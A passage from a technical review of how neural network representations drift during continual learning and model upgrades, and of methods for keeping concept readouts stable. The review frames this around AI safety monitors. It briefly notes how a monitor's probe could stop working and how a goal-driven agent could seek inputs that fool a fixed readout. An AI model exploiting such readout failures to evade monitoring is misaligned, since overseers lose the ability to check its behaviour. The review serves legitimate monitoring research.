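$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\kappa^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{old}}/\kappa)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{new}}/\kappa)\big),$$

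where $z^{\text{old}}$ and $z^{\text{new}}$ are the copy's scores and the current network's, and $\kappa=2$ evens out the probabilities so that low-scoring classes count for more.

Replay preserved performance on the old tasks best overall, yet the activations on first-task images moved further with each new task. With LwF, the activations drifted at an intermediate rate and the network forgot less than with plain training. A strong form of EWC, which kept a separate penalty for every earlier task, nearly froze the representations, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

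Much of the drift under replay resembled a rotation. After 19 further tasks, the layers in the last three of the network's four stages still had a similarity of about 0.68 to 0.80 by CKA, which ignores rotations. The individual activation vectors had changed much more. A readout refitted after the drift could probably still work, but an old one might not. The kind of readout may also matter. In the recurrent network that Si and Qin trained, each unit's average activity over a trial kept a similarity of about 0.63 across all 18 tasks, compared with 0.43 for the timing of its activity.

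Filus and colleagues report accuracies for the same kinds of method on their two sets of five image classes. Their replay method, DER++, also stores the network's earlier outputs on the old images and trains the network to reproduce them.

| Method | First task, before second | First task, after second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
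| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |

EWC forgot as much as plain training here, whereas Si and Qin's version hardly changed. The EWC network was also far behind after the first task, when there was no old task to protect, so its other training settings were presumably worse. Neither experiment is a fair test of EWC at its best.

### Anchoring two stages of a network

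To test whether drift itself helps a network learn, Si and Qin added an anchor to replay. After the first task they stored the outputs $r_1^\ell(x)$ of the third and fourth stages on a set $\mathcal P$ of first-task images. Later training minimized

$$L=L_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_a\,\Big\langle \frac{\lVert r_\theta^\ell(x)-r_1^\ell(x)\rVert^2}{\langle\lVert r_1^\ell\rVert^2\rangle}\Big\rangle_{x\in\mathcal P,\;\ell\in\{3,4\}},$$

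where the angle brackets are averages and $r_\theta^\ell(x)$ is the current output. A value of 0.01 for the averaged fraction means that activations have typically moved by a tenth of their length.

Raising $\lambda_a$ reduced drift but impaired new learning, and it barely changed accuracy on the first task. Since replay already preserved the first task, the anchor had no benefit for anyone who cared only about the network's answers. Someone with a fixed readout might still accept the impaired learning in exchange for less drift.

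Si and Qin caution that their comparison doesn't rank the four methods, which they did not match for performance on old tasks, performance on new tasks or how far the weights moved. They also note that every network learned the tasks in the same order and that each test identified the task. The anchor might also have restricted learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and a different anchor might restrict it less.

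The obvious way to reduce the resources an anchor needs is to constrain fewer numbers. This penalty covers all 75,264 numbers that the two stages together output for each image.

### Blocking a few directions

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, restricted 8 to 24 directions. They chose directions along which the network had already been changing, so the experiment is a demanding test of whether a small restriction interferes little with learning.

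They trained four pretrained image networks on sequences of tasks with replay. For each, they recorded how the activations on first-task images moved during the second task, subtracted the average movement, and found the main directions of what remained. Pooling these over six runs gave a fixed subspace, which they call a scaffold, within activations of 192 to 1,024 dimensions. If the rows of $D$ are the movements of individual images and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a subspace, the share of movement inside it is

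$$C(D,U)=\frac{\lVert DU\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}.$$

In separate runs, this share was higher for the scaffold than for comparable random subspaces at every later task. Early experience helped determine which directions a network kept using. When two copies of a network learned different second tasks and then the same third task, each copy moved more within the scaffold from its own second task than within the scaffold from the other copy's.

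Then they tried to block this movement while the network learned its last task. The penalty was

$$\frac{\lambda}{mr}\,\big\lVert H\,(Z-Z_0)\,U\big\rVert_F^2,$$

where $Z$ and $Z_0$ hold the current and earlier activations on $m$ stored images, $r$ is the number of directions and $H$ subtracts the average movement. They compared the scaffold with random directions in two ways. In one, λ was 100 for both. In the other, they chose random subspaces in which the activations normally moved as much as in the scaffold, and adjusted λ until the penalty removed the same amount of movement. The table gives accuracy on the new task, averaged over five passes through the data.

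| Network and dataset | No penalty | Scaffold | Random, same λ | Random, same movement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 67.4% | 74.4% | 89.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 77.4% | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 82.3% |
| DeiT, CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 91.2% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 76.1% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
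| Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 64.2% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 88.2% |

Blocking the scaffold lowered scores by 6 to 21 points, averaged over five passes, compared with using no penalty. Part of this gap came from slower learning. The reported averages imply that the gap at the fifth pass was between 0 and 17 points, smaller than the five-pass average in every row.

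Deng and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the scaffold did 6 to 22 points worse than random directions. But in the ResNets, a λ of 1 or less was enough to remove that much movement along the random directions, while the scaffold required 100, so some of the gap could come from the penalty's strength rather than the directions. With λ at 100 for both, the gap shrinks to between 0.4 and 8.3 points, and in three of the eight rows it could be due to chance. Strength clearly matters, because with λ at 10 the effect of blocking the scaffold ranged from a loss of 13.6 points to a gain of 1.4.

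The ResNet rows are the most encouraging for someone protecting a concept. A penalty removed about 90% (CIFAR-10) and 96% (CIFAR-100) of the movement along a small set of random directions, and the network learned the new task about as well as it did without the penalty. Holding a few directions nearly still can therefore have almost no effect on how well a network learns a new task, even if activations normally move along them.

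This penalty would be unsuitable for a monitor, though, because it ignores any movement that all the images share. Such a shift could push every score across the monitor's threshold. Leaving out $H$ would fix this but make the constraint stricter.

### Sparse autoencoders

Scaffold directions have no obvious meaning, and protecting a particular concept requires a direction for that concept. A probe provides one if someone has labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands without labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary:

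$$z=g(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ measures how strongly one dictionary entry is present, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that entry's direction. The function $g$ sets most of $z$ to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap.

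Researchers name a dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One entry might respond to propeller planes. The names are approximate, and the dictionary may not have an entry for the concept someone wants.

Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, use sparse autoencoders to decide what a LoRA adapter may change. Their readout for concept $j$ is

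$$f_j(h)=\max(0,\;w_j\cdot h+b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. This is a fixed dot product with a threshold, much like a monitor's probe. They work with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and with Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionary for layer 19 has 32,768 entries, at most 32 of them active for any token.

These dictionaries also fit some inputs poorly. The one for CLIP accounts for 87% of the variation in activations on a set of photographs of everyday objects but only 23% on computer-drawn shapes, so a concept readout taken from it would be much less trustworthy on the shapes.

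### Confining the update and anchoring the concepts

Their method, concept-guided retention, adds two penalties to the loss on the new task. Before training, it runs the new task's data through the original model and picks two sets of concepts. The task set $S_{\text{task}}$ contains the concepts with the largest estimated effect on the new task's loss. The retention set $S_{\text{ret}}$ contains the remaining concepts that are most active on the same data.

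The first penalty confines the adapter's weight change ΔW to the task concepts:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=\lVert (I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\rVert_F^2,$$

where $U$ spans their directions. The second anchors the readings of the retention concepts:

$$L_{\text{anc}}=\mathbb E_x\sum_{j\in S_{\text{ret}}}\big(f_j(h(x))-f_j(h_0(x))\big)^2,$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activation.

The first penalty can't replace the second because concepts overlap. Suppose the only task direction is (1,0) and another concept's readout vector is (0.6,0.8). An update that adds (5,0) to the activation stays within the task direction but raises the other concept's reading by 3. Kowsar and colleagues prove more generally that an update within the task directions can change a retained reading by any amount.

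They fine-tuned CLIP on ten image tasks and tested it on four other image datasets. The original model averaged 82.6% accuracy on those four, compared with 74.1% after ordinary LoRA training and 80.2% with the two penalties added. Average accuracy on the ten fine-tuning tasks was also slightly higher with the penalties (77.1%, against 76.3%). The penalties improved retention with all six adapter designs tested.

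The clearest exception in learning was reading house numbers from photographs, where accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with every adapter design. CLIP presumably had to change its features more to read digits than to tell one flower from another.

In the language test, they trained Llama on instructions and measured how many trivia questions it could still answer. The original model scored 61.5%, the LoRA model 27.6% and the LoRA model with both penalties 43.5%. A judge model rated the quality of the answers at 5.8 out of 10 without the penalties and 6.2 with them. With a different adapter, AdaptFormer, the penalties raised the trivia score from 38.1% to 59.4% but lowered the quality rating from 5.0 to 4.4.

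The anchor held the readings in place. On three image tasks, drift in the retention concepts stayed near 0.01 with the two penalties, compared with about 0.06 to 0.09 under methods that constrain only the weights. The models' accuracy also depended on these concepts. Deleting all 128 of them from the trained models lowered accuracy on the old image datasets by about 10 points, while deleting 128 random active ones barely lowered it.

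### Which concepts to anchor

Kowsar and colleagues compared several anchor sets on two tasks, identifying aircraft and identifying birds. They measured retention by accuracy on CIFAR-100, one of the old image datasets.

| Version | Aircraft accuracy | Retention after aircraft | Bird accuracy | Retention after birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 59.3% | 53.1% | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| Confining penalty only | 59.8% | 66.3% | 75.6% | 66.9% |
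| Anchor on 128 most active concepts | 60.1% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 73.2% |
| Anchor on 128 random concepts | 59.6% | 69.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| Anchor on 128 least active concepts | 59.4% | 64.8% | 76.1% | 67.9% |
| Anchor on all concepts outside task set | 60.0% | 66.4% | 75.9% | 68.6% |
| Anchor on whole representation | 59.5% | 64.8% | 75.9% | 67.2% |

Anchoring all the concepts outside the task set lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.5 points compared with anchoring only the selected set, and repeated runs varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The paper says that anchoring every concept works against the new task, but this effect is tiny in its results. Retention dropped more, by about 5 points.

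That difference seems to arise because the average includes thousands of rarely active concepts, which dilute the important ones. When Kowsar and colleagues anchored all the active concepts but weighted each one by its usual activity, retention was 73.0% and 74.1%, at least as good as with the selected set. Anchoring many concepts was therefore not harmful in itself. The main advantage of the selected set is that it is short enough for a person to inspect.

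In the table, anchoring the least active concepts did about as well as the confining penalty alone, so the anchor apparently contributed almost nothing. If a concept stays inactive on all the training data, its reading is zero before and after training, and the penalty is zero too. This matters for safety uses because a concept such as "request for a weapon" would rarely be active on harmless training data. The selection rule would skip it, and adding it by hand would hardly help. As with ProCon, the remedy is to include inputs that activate the concept.

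### Lost and hidden concepts

An old readout can stop finding a concept either because the network has lost the concept or because the readout no longer aligns with how the network represents it. Filus and colleagues applied this distinction to individual concepts. After a network had learned a task, they trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and listed the active concepts, meaning those whose activation exceeded its own average on at least 5% of the images. Later they passed the same task's images through the updated network and the old autoencoder, and counted concepts that were no longer active as seemingly deleted.

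They then fitted a linear map from the new activations $h'$ to the old ones $h$,

$$\min_{W,b}\;\mathbb E\,\lVert Wh'+b-h\rVert^2,$$

and checked which concepts came back. Many did. With LwF, on two tasks of 20 picture classes each, almost none of the concepts were still missing after the map. A nonlinear map did not do significantly better.

This repair could also work for a monitor. Applying the old readout $r$ to the mapped activation gives

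$$r\cdot(Wh'+b)=(W^{\top}r)\cdot h'+r\cdot b,$$

which is just a new linear readout. Fitting the map requires stored activations but no labels, and one map repairs every linear readout of the layer, as far as a linear repair is possible. Someone would have to refit it after each round of training.

For every seemingly deleted concept, whether or not the map restored it, Filus and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the new activations whether the concept had originally been present. They found no concept that was completely lost. But they counted a concept as lost only if the F1 score was exactly zero, meaning the classifier never correctly detected it. Random guessing would usually score higher, so the result is weak evidence that nothing disappeared. The average scores, which are more informative, fell over ten tasks under plain training and DER++ but stayed almost constant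 under LwF.

On the ten-task sequence, DER++ gave the most accurate answers overall, but LwF kept old concepts easier to recover than DER++ did. So a method that preserves answers well can be worse at preserving the internal features a readout depends on.

### Anchoring to human labels

An anchor can also tie a representation to human labels instead of its own earlier values. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, do this during an initial training phase and then freeze all the weights. Their network turns each image into a short vector $z$. A separate small network $k$ has to predict human-labelled concepts $c$ from $z$, such as whether a handwritten character has a loop, and the training loss is

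$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_c\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(k(z),c\big),$$

where BCE is the usual loss for yes/no predictions. The anchor is soft because $z$ can also contain information that the labels leave out. In one case, it distinguished open-topped 4s from 7s that had nearly the same concept readings.

The system learns new classes by storing a few labelled examples, which a frozen classifier called TabPFN compares with each new image. The system isn't trained further, so the concept anchor doesn't restrain any later training. It averaged 79.4% accuracy on digits that arrived two at a time, better than four other methods. On rotated digits it averaged 78.9%, far below the 95.8% of a method that kept training. TabPFN with ordinary image features scored 63.8% and 78.5% on the two tests, but that comparison changes the whole image encoder, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the anchor.

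Keeping a concept stable does not guarantee that the classifier will keep using it in the same way. In one run, accuracy on 2s and 3s fell from 80% to 56% when 6s and 7s arrived, even though the concept readings for the 2s and 3s had changed by only about 0.03 on average. (They could change at all because the frozen network also takes the stored examples as input.) Most of the errors were 2s that the system now labelled as 7s, because their concept readings were nearly the same as those of the stored 7s.

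### Does protecting less cost less?

Judging by a simple count, protecting one concept should require far fewer constraints than protecting a whole layer. For 150 probe images, Si and Qin's anchor would hold over 11 million numbers, about as many as ResNet-18 has weights, while one readout would hold 150. The whole-layer anchor also penalizes rotations and other changes that wouldn't affect a single readout.

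Suppose the new task pushes a layer's activations in direction $g$, and the readout vector for a concept is $v$. Keeping the readout fixed removes the part of $g$ along $v$, which accounts for a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of $g$'s squared length, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions, that fraction averages 1/4,096, so almost all of the change remains. The fraction approaches 1 only if the new task requires changing the concept itself.

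Deng and colleagues' results show that such counts can be misleading. Their penalty held at most 24 numbers for each of 500 stored images, or 12,000 in all, yet the ResNets still lost 14 and 21 points. ProCon, with one number per layer, also slowed new learning when the constraint was strong throughout. The same weights produce the activations for old and new inputs, so holding a few numbers very firmly can restrict much else. The harm seems to depend more on the penalty's strength, and on whether new learning relies on the protected directions, than on how many numbers the penalty covers.

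In the concept-guided tests, anchoring everything hindered new learning only slightly more than anchoring selected concepts, so the results are weak evidence for selective protection. Each model learned only one new task, through a small adapter, and most of the tasks evidently required little change to the anchored concepts. Si and Qin's networks started with only five kinds of picture and learned 19 further tasks, so they had much more left to learn.

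A direct comparison would train the same network on a long series of tasks while holding fixed one concept's reading, a random reading or the whole layer. The penalties would need tuning so that the protected readings drifted by the same small amount in each case. Holding only the concept's reading fixed would probably have a large advantage on tasks unrelated to the concept, but little advantage on tasks that require the network to revise it.

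## Keeping an embedding usable when a stronger model replaces the old one

An image search system stores a vector, called an embedding, for every picture and finds pictures of the same person or object by looking for nearby vectors. When a better model replaces the old one, the new embeddings generally don't match the stored ones, because two separately trained networks put the same picture in unrelated places. The operator then has to run the new model on the whole collection, which may contain billions of pictures, and some of the originals may be gone.

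Keeping an embedding usable when the model is replaced is a harder version of the problem in the earlier sections, because the new network often has a different design and starts from random weights. There are then no old weights to freeze or pull back toward, so training has to build a new representation that still works with the old readouts.

### When a new embedding counts as compatible

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, gave the problem its standard definition. Let $\phi_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $\phi_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the two models' embeddings of a picture $x$, and let $d$ measure distance. The new model is compatible if, for every pair of pictures,

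$$d(\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i),\phi_{\text{old}}(x_j))\le d(\phi_{\text{old}}(x_i),\phi_{\text{old}}(x_j))\quad\text{when } x_i, x_j \text{ show the same person},$$

and the inequality is reversed when they show different people. The definition lets the embeddings move, as long as they move toward the right stored pictures and away from the wrong ones. Of the four senses of "fixed" described at the start, this is closest to the one in which the old readout still gives right answers.

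It isn't feasible to check every pair in a large collection, so researchers compare accuracies instead. The new model passes if searching the old stored vectors (the gallery) with its queries finds the right person more often than searching with the old model's queries. A copy of the old model satisfies the strict definition but fails this test because it is no more accurate.

### Training with the old classifier

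Face models usually learn as classifiers. The network turns a picture into an embedding, and a final layer with weights $w$ gives a score to each person in the training set. Backward-compatible training (BCT) keeps the old model's final layer frozen and trains the new embedding to work with it as well as with a new one:

$$L=L(w_{\text{new}},\phi_{\text{new}};\text{new data})+\lambda\,L(w_{\text{old}},\phi_{\text{new}};\text{old data}).$$

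The second term uses the old classifier as a set of fixed readouts, one per person. It penalizes wrong outputs from those readouts but no other change in the embedding.

Shen and colleagues trained an old model on the photographs of half the people in a set of 1.7 million celebrity photographs, and new models on the whole set. The table shows how often a search found the right person in a separate collection, with the match threshold set so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery gave a false match.

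| Model for queries | Model for gallery | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, unconstrained | Old | 0.0% |
| New, anchored to old embeddings | Old | 0.5% |
| New, learning without forgetting | Old | 59.3% |
| New, BCT | Old | 67.2% |
| New, extended BCT | Old | 70.7% |
| New, BCT | Same new model | 73.9% |
| New, extended BCT | Same new model | 74.4% |
| New, unconstrained | Same new model | 76.9% |

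BCT gives the operator 45% of the possible improvement without re-encoding the gallery. Once the gallery has been re-encoded, the constraint lowers accuracy by 3.0 points, from 76.9% for the unconstrained model to 73.9% for the compatible one. The extended version reduces this gap to 2.5 points by adding the new people to the old classifier, with the average of each person's old embeddings as the weights. In a second test, on recognizing pedestrians across cameras, the compatible model scored 60.1%, only 0.2 points below the unconstrained model's 60.3%, but using it for queries on the old gallery improved on the old model by only 2.1 points.

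The anchor, which penalized the squared distance between new and old embeddings, hardly worked at all. Shen and colleagues suggest that such a penalty is too local and restrictive. But a penalty strong enough to reproduce the old embeddings should give about the old accuracy, so a score of 0.5% suggests that theirs was too weak. (Si and Qin's anchor did limit drift, but their network started from its old weights.)

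Changes in network design mattered less than changes in the geometry of the embedding. A deeper network with embeddings twice as long reached 69.5% on the old gallery, but forcing every entry of the new embedding to be zero or positive reduced accuracy to 17.7%. BCT also failed when the old model was trained with an ordinary classification loss and the new one with a loss that enforces a margin between people, as accuracy fell from 54.2% to 45.5%.

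Matching the old vectors still conflicts with making the best new ones. *BT^2* (2022) reduces this conflict by giving the new embedding extra dimensions, so that new information need not displace what the old readouts use. On ImageNet, a large set of object photographs, this reached 47.8% with the old gallery and 66.5% with a re-encoded one, improvements of 6.5% and 2.8% over BCT. However, the extra dimensions make the embedding larger, and this growth would accumulate over many upgrades.

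### Choosing the classifier in advance

BCT reuses whatever final layer the old model learned. *Stationary Representations* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes that layer before any model trains. It uses a regular simplex, a set of $d+1$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions that are all equally far apart, so an embedding with 1,023 entries has 1,024 directions. Each class permanently gets one direction, and the unused ones are reserved for future classes. Every model in the series learns to place pictures of class $y$ near the same vector $w_y$.

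The reason this helps fits in a few lines. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and the old model's embeddings of class $y$ average $m_{\text{old}}\,w_y$, where $m_{\text{old}}$ is below 1 and is larger when the class forms a tighter cluster. Define $m_{\text{new}}$ in the same way. For two different pictures, the average cosine between a new query and an old stored vector is

$$m_{\text{new}}\,m_{\text{old}}\;(w_y\cdot w_z),\qquad w_y\cdot w_y=1,\quad w_y\cdot w_z=-\tfrac1d\ \text{ for } y\ne z .$$

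If the old value is 0.8 and the new one is 0.9, the average cosine rises from 0.64 to 0.72 within a class and becomes slightly more negative between classes, so both parts of the compatibility definition hold on average. With 1,024 directions, however, the average between classes falls only from −0.0006 to −0.0007, so nearly all the benefit comes from pictures of the same class.

The 2024 paper used ordinary distance rather than cosine distance and could prove only the same-class half. With ordinary distance, a cluster's spread adds to its average distance from other clusters, so tightening the cluster brings it slightly closer to them. In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) switched to cosine distance and proved both halves. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi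 and colleagues (2026) derived the general conditions: each class must keep its direction, and different classes must be more than 90° apart.

The proofs assume that every class cluster tightens when the model improves. That is plausible for a model that only gets better at the same classes, but one that learns finer distinctions might loosen some clusters. For example, it might spread out its embeddings of dogs as it learns to tell breeds apart.

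In the 2024 experiments, a network learned 100 classes of object and then went through a series of further tasks. Twice during the series, a version trained on more classes replaced it. After 7 tasks, 95% of the pairs of newer and older models passed the accuracy test, and after 31 tasks 65% did. No pairs passed with a version of BCT adapted to the same setting. The fixed classifier explains only part of this result. The method also has a second loss term that pulls each picture's new embedding toward its embedding under the previous model. With an earlier method that used the same classifier but a different second term, only 5% and 21% of pairs passed.

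Fixing the geometry lowers accuracy at first. On bird species, the 2026 paper reports an average accuracy of 41.6% after one update, compared with 44.9% for the adapted BCT. After 30 updates, the fixed geometry was ahead, with 42.0% to the adapted BCT's 38.3%. The fixed classifier limited the embedding to 179 entries, while the other methods had 2,048, which may explain some of the early gap.

Every model in the series must also use the same fixed classifier, and someone who downloads a public model can't count on that. Ricci and colleagues remove this requirement by using a model's class scores, suitably centered and scaled, as its embedding, so any two classifiers with the same labels share a set of coordinates. In a series of 50 models, each trained from scratch, 39% of the pairs passed the accuracy test with one version of this method, compared with 1% for BCT. Average accuracy was 19.4%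 with this version and 15.8% with BCT. With two models, both methods passed, and BCT was more accurate (40.6% against 36.3%).

### As the gap between the models grows

The newest experiments cover larger upgrades. *VIBRA* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2026) uses CLIP and similar models to search for captions with images and for images with captions. It trains the new model to find the right captions among the old vectors rather than to copy the old model's query, because a perfect copy would repeat all of the old model's mistakes. Training also uses a third model, which the finished system doesn't need.

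The table combines their results on one set of photographs with a further experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which the old face model was trained on 25%, 50% or 90% of the people. The last column shows how much worse the compatible model performs when searching the old gallery than an unconstrained model does when searching a re-encoded gallery.

| Source | Upgrade | Old model | New queries, old gallery | All re-encoded | Shortfall (points) |
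|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 90% to 100% of people | 74.5% | 74.6% | 76.9% | 2 |
| Shen and colleagues | 50% to 100% | 59.3% | 67.2% | 76.9% | 10 |
| Shen and colleagues | 25% to 100% | 26.8% | 34.2% | 76.9% | 43 |
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP, small to large | 40.7% | 51.6% | 48.7% | −3 |
| Yang and colleagues | MetaCLIP to SigLIP2 | 43.3% | 61.3% | 69.1% | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP to SigLIP2 | 40.7% | 54.0% | 69.1% | 15 |

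In both studies, the accuracy lost by not re-encoding the gallery grows with the gap between the old and new models. The two CLIP rows start from the same old gallery. Choosing the much stronger SigLIP2 over the larger CLIP as the new model adds 20 points of accuracy if the operator re-encodes everything, and 2 points if not. Across five upgrades and five datasets, VIBRA matched or beat re-encoding in 16 of 20 comparisons for the two smaller upgrades, but always trailed it for the three larger ones, by up to 21.5 points. VIBRA's wins probably come from its extra training and its third model, which the re-encoded models lacked.

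Much of the shortfall arises because the old model made the stored vectors, and a query can't recover a distinction that they lack. Someone who wants a monitor to survive an upgrade cares more about how much the constraint worsens the new model itself, which is the 3.0 points in the first table. In another of Shen and colleagues' upgrades, from 25% to 50% of the people, the loss was 3.3 points, although the unconstrained model's lead over the old one was about twice as large (37 points, compared with 18). Two upgrades are too few to establish how the loss changes with the size of that lead, and Ricci and colleagues write that compatible models often fall short of independently trained ones.

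It takes less work to leave the new model unconstrained and fit a map from its embeddings to the old ones, similar to the linear repair that Filus and colleagues used on drifted activations. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of map on 15 pairs of models for searching text and code. On 14 pairs, even the best map was worse than keeping the old model. In a typical case, the old model found 83% of the relevant documents and the new one 88%, while the best map scored 27 points below the old model. The exception was a pair of language models from the same family, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, where the map gained 0.4 points. In VIBRA's image tests, maps often beat the old model. The outcome seems to depend on how similar the two embedding spaces are and how much better the new model is.

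### How close this comes to a test of a capability gain

Most of the methods in earlier sections dealt with modest further training of one network. Here the successor can be a different and much better network, and the old readouts still work. They can even work better than before, because the successor's embeddings are more accurate. These results also test the representation directly, since the old vectors and classifier are applied unchanged.

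The readouts, however, cover narrow concepts, such as who is in a photograph or what kind of object it shows. The right answer doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so learning to recognize faces better and keeping the old readouts correct mostly require the same thing. A concept such as "harmful request" is less settled, and a more capable model might draw its boundaries differently.

The training also relies on correct labels. Methods that only copy the old model, such as learning without forgetting, stayed about as accurate as that model. BCT and VIBRA became more accurate because they could use labelled examples to determine which of the old model's answers to keep and which to correct. That guidance would be missing for a concept that people can't label reliably in the situations a stronger model will face.

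Nothing in a search system optimizes for a high readout. A face model isn't rewarded for finding strange pictures that the old classifier mistakes for a celebrity. An agent whose goal depended on a readout would have a reason to look for such inputs, and average accuracy on ordinary photographs is little evidence of how accurate the readout would be on them.

### What size changes without any protection

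Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that pretrained image and language models kept more of their old accuracy when they learned new tasks, and that this advantage grew with the size of the model and of its pretraining data. They also found that the representations of different classes became closer to perpendicular with scale, which fits the overlap explanation from the two-weight unit. Neither finding shows that the representations stay fixed. They could all rotate together, so an old readout might stop working.

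Size also delays the loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the token encoding) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They discarded the copy so that the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

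At first, training on the other languages generally helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Later it made every model slower. The 5-million-weight model began to get worse after the first rotation, and the 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The turning point follows

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Because the exponent is below 1, the delay grows more slowly than the model. Ten times as many weights postpone the turning point by a factor of 6.7. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

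Those two figures are extrapolated well beyond the largest model in the experiment, and two of the eight models lie some way off the line. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite Jacob Springer and colleagues' 2025 work on overtraining as some support. In that work, 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent decline by 2 trillion. The law also describes when learning starts to slow, which is long before a model stops learning. The effects were small: the largest model's score improved by a little over 1.5% before it began to worsen.

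Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of language were not the cause. These runs did not protect old knowledge, so the loss did not come from gradient projection using up free directions. It still complicates any long-term measurement of how much protection slows learning, because a protected network that learns slowly after trillions of tokens might have slowed down anyway. An unprotected network has to be trained alongside it for comparison.

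The law is based entirely on the model's behavior. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and how narrowly attention was focused, but none of these consistently tracked the slowdown. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the feed-forward units in one layer became nearly inactive. A readout that depended on such a layer could fail even if the model's predictions remained good, but the experiments didn't include a fixed readout.

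### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. When both reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the new and original models' answers on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can move far from it, depending on the answers it is given.

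Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, giving the correct answer A with probability 0.4 and an equally correct answer B with probability 0.1. Strengthening its own successes in proportion gives A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. The KL divergence from the original is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=\ln 2\approx0.69 ,$$

the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Imitating a teacher who always answers B gives $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.3$. Both models end up always correct, but the second has moved more than three times as far.

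This is again mainly evidence about behavior, because both the KL divergence and the forgetting are measured on the models' outputs. Small changes in outputs probably accompany smaller changes inside the models, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation.

The advantage should also shrink as the gain in capability grows. If the original model answers correctly with probability $p$, a model that is always right must move by at least $\ln(1/p)$. This minimum is 0.69 when the original succeeds half the time and 6.9 when it succeeds once in a thousand tries. Reinforcement learning can pick the solution nearest to the original model, but that solution is still far away if the original almost entirely lacked the ability.

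## Fixing the concept that an advanced agent's goal refers to

Some researchers have proposed using a concept inside an agent as the agent's goal. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested finding the concept "human flourishing" inside a learning agent and giving it a high value that never changes. The agent would then favor plans it associates with human flourishing. If the concept changed later, the goal would change too, so the concept has to stay right even in situations nobody has seen yet. Nobody has built such an agent, and the arguments for and against the idea are almost entirely theoretical.

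### Beliefs, desires and the proposed edit

Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can figure out how to do things it has never done before. He expects AGI to learn much as he thinks a brain does. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes two learning processes that both run all the time. One learns how the world works from observation, and the agent uses that knowledge to make plans. The other uses rewards to adjust what the agent finds good or bad. For example, a person gains a belief through the first process by hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and a desire through the second by trying a new activity and enjoying it.

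In a rough model, the value of a plan is a sum over the concepts in it:

$$V(\text{plan})=\sum_i c_i(\text{plan})\,v_i,$$

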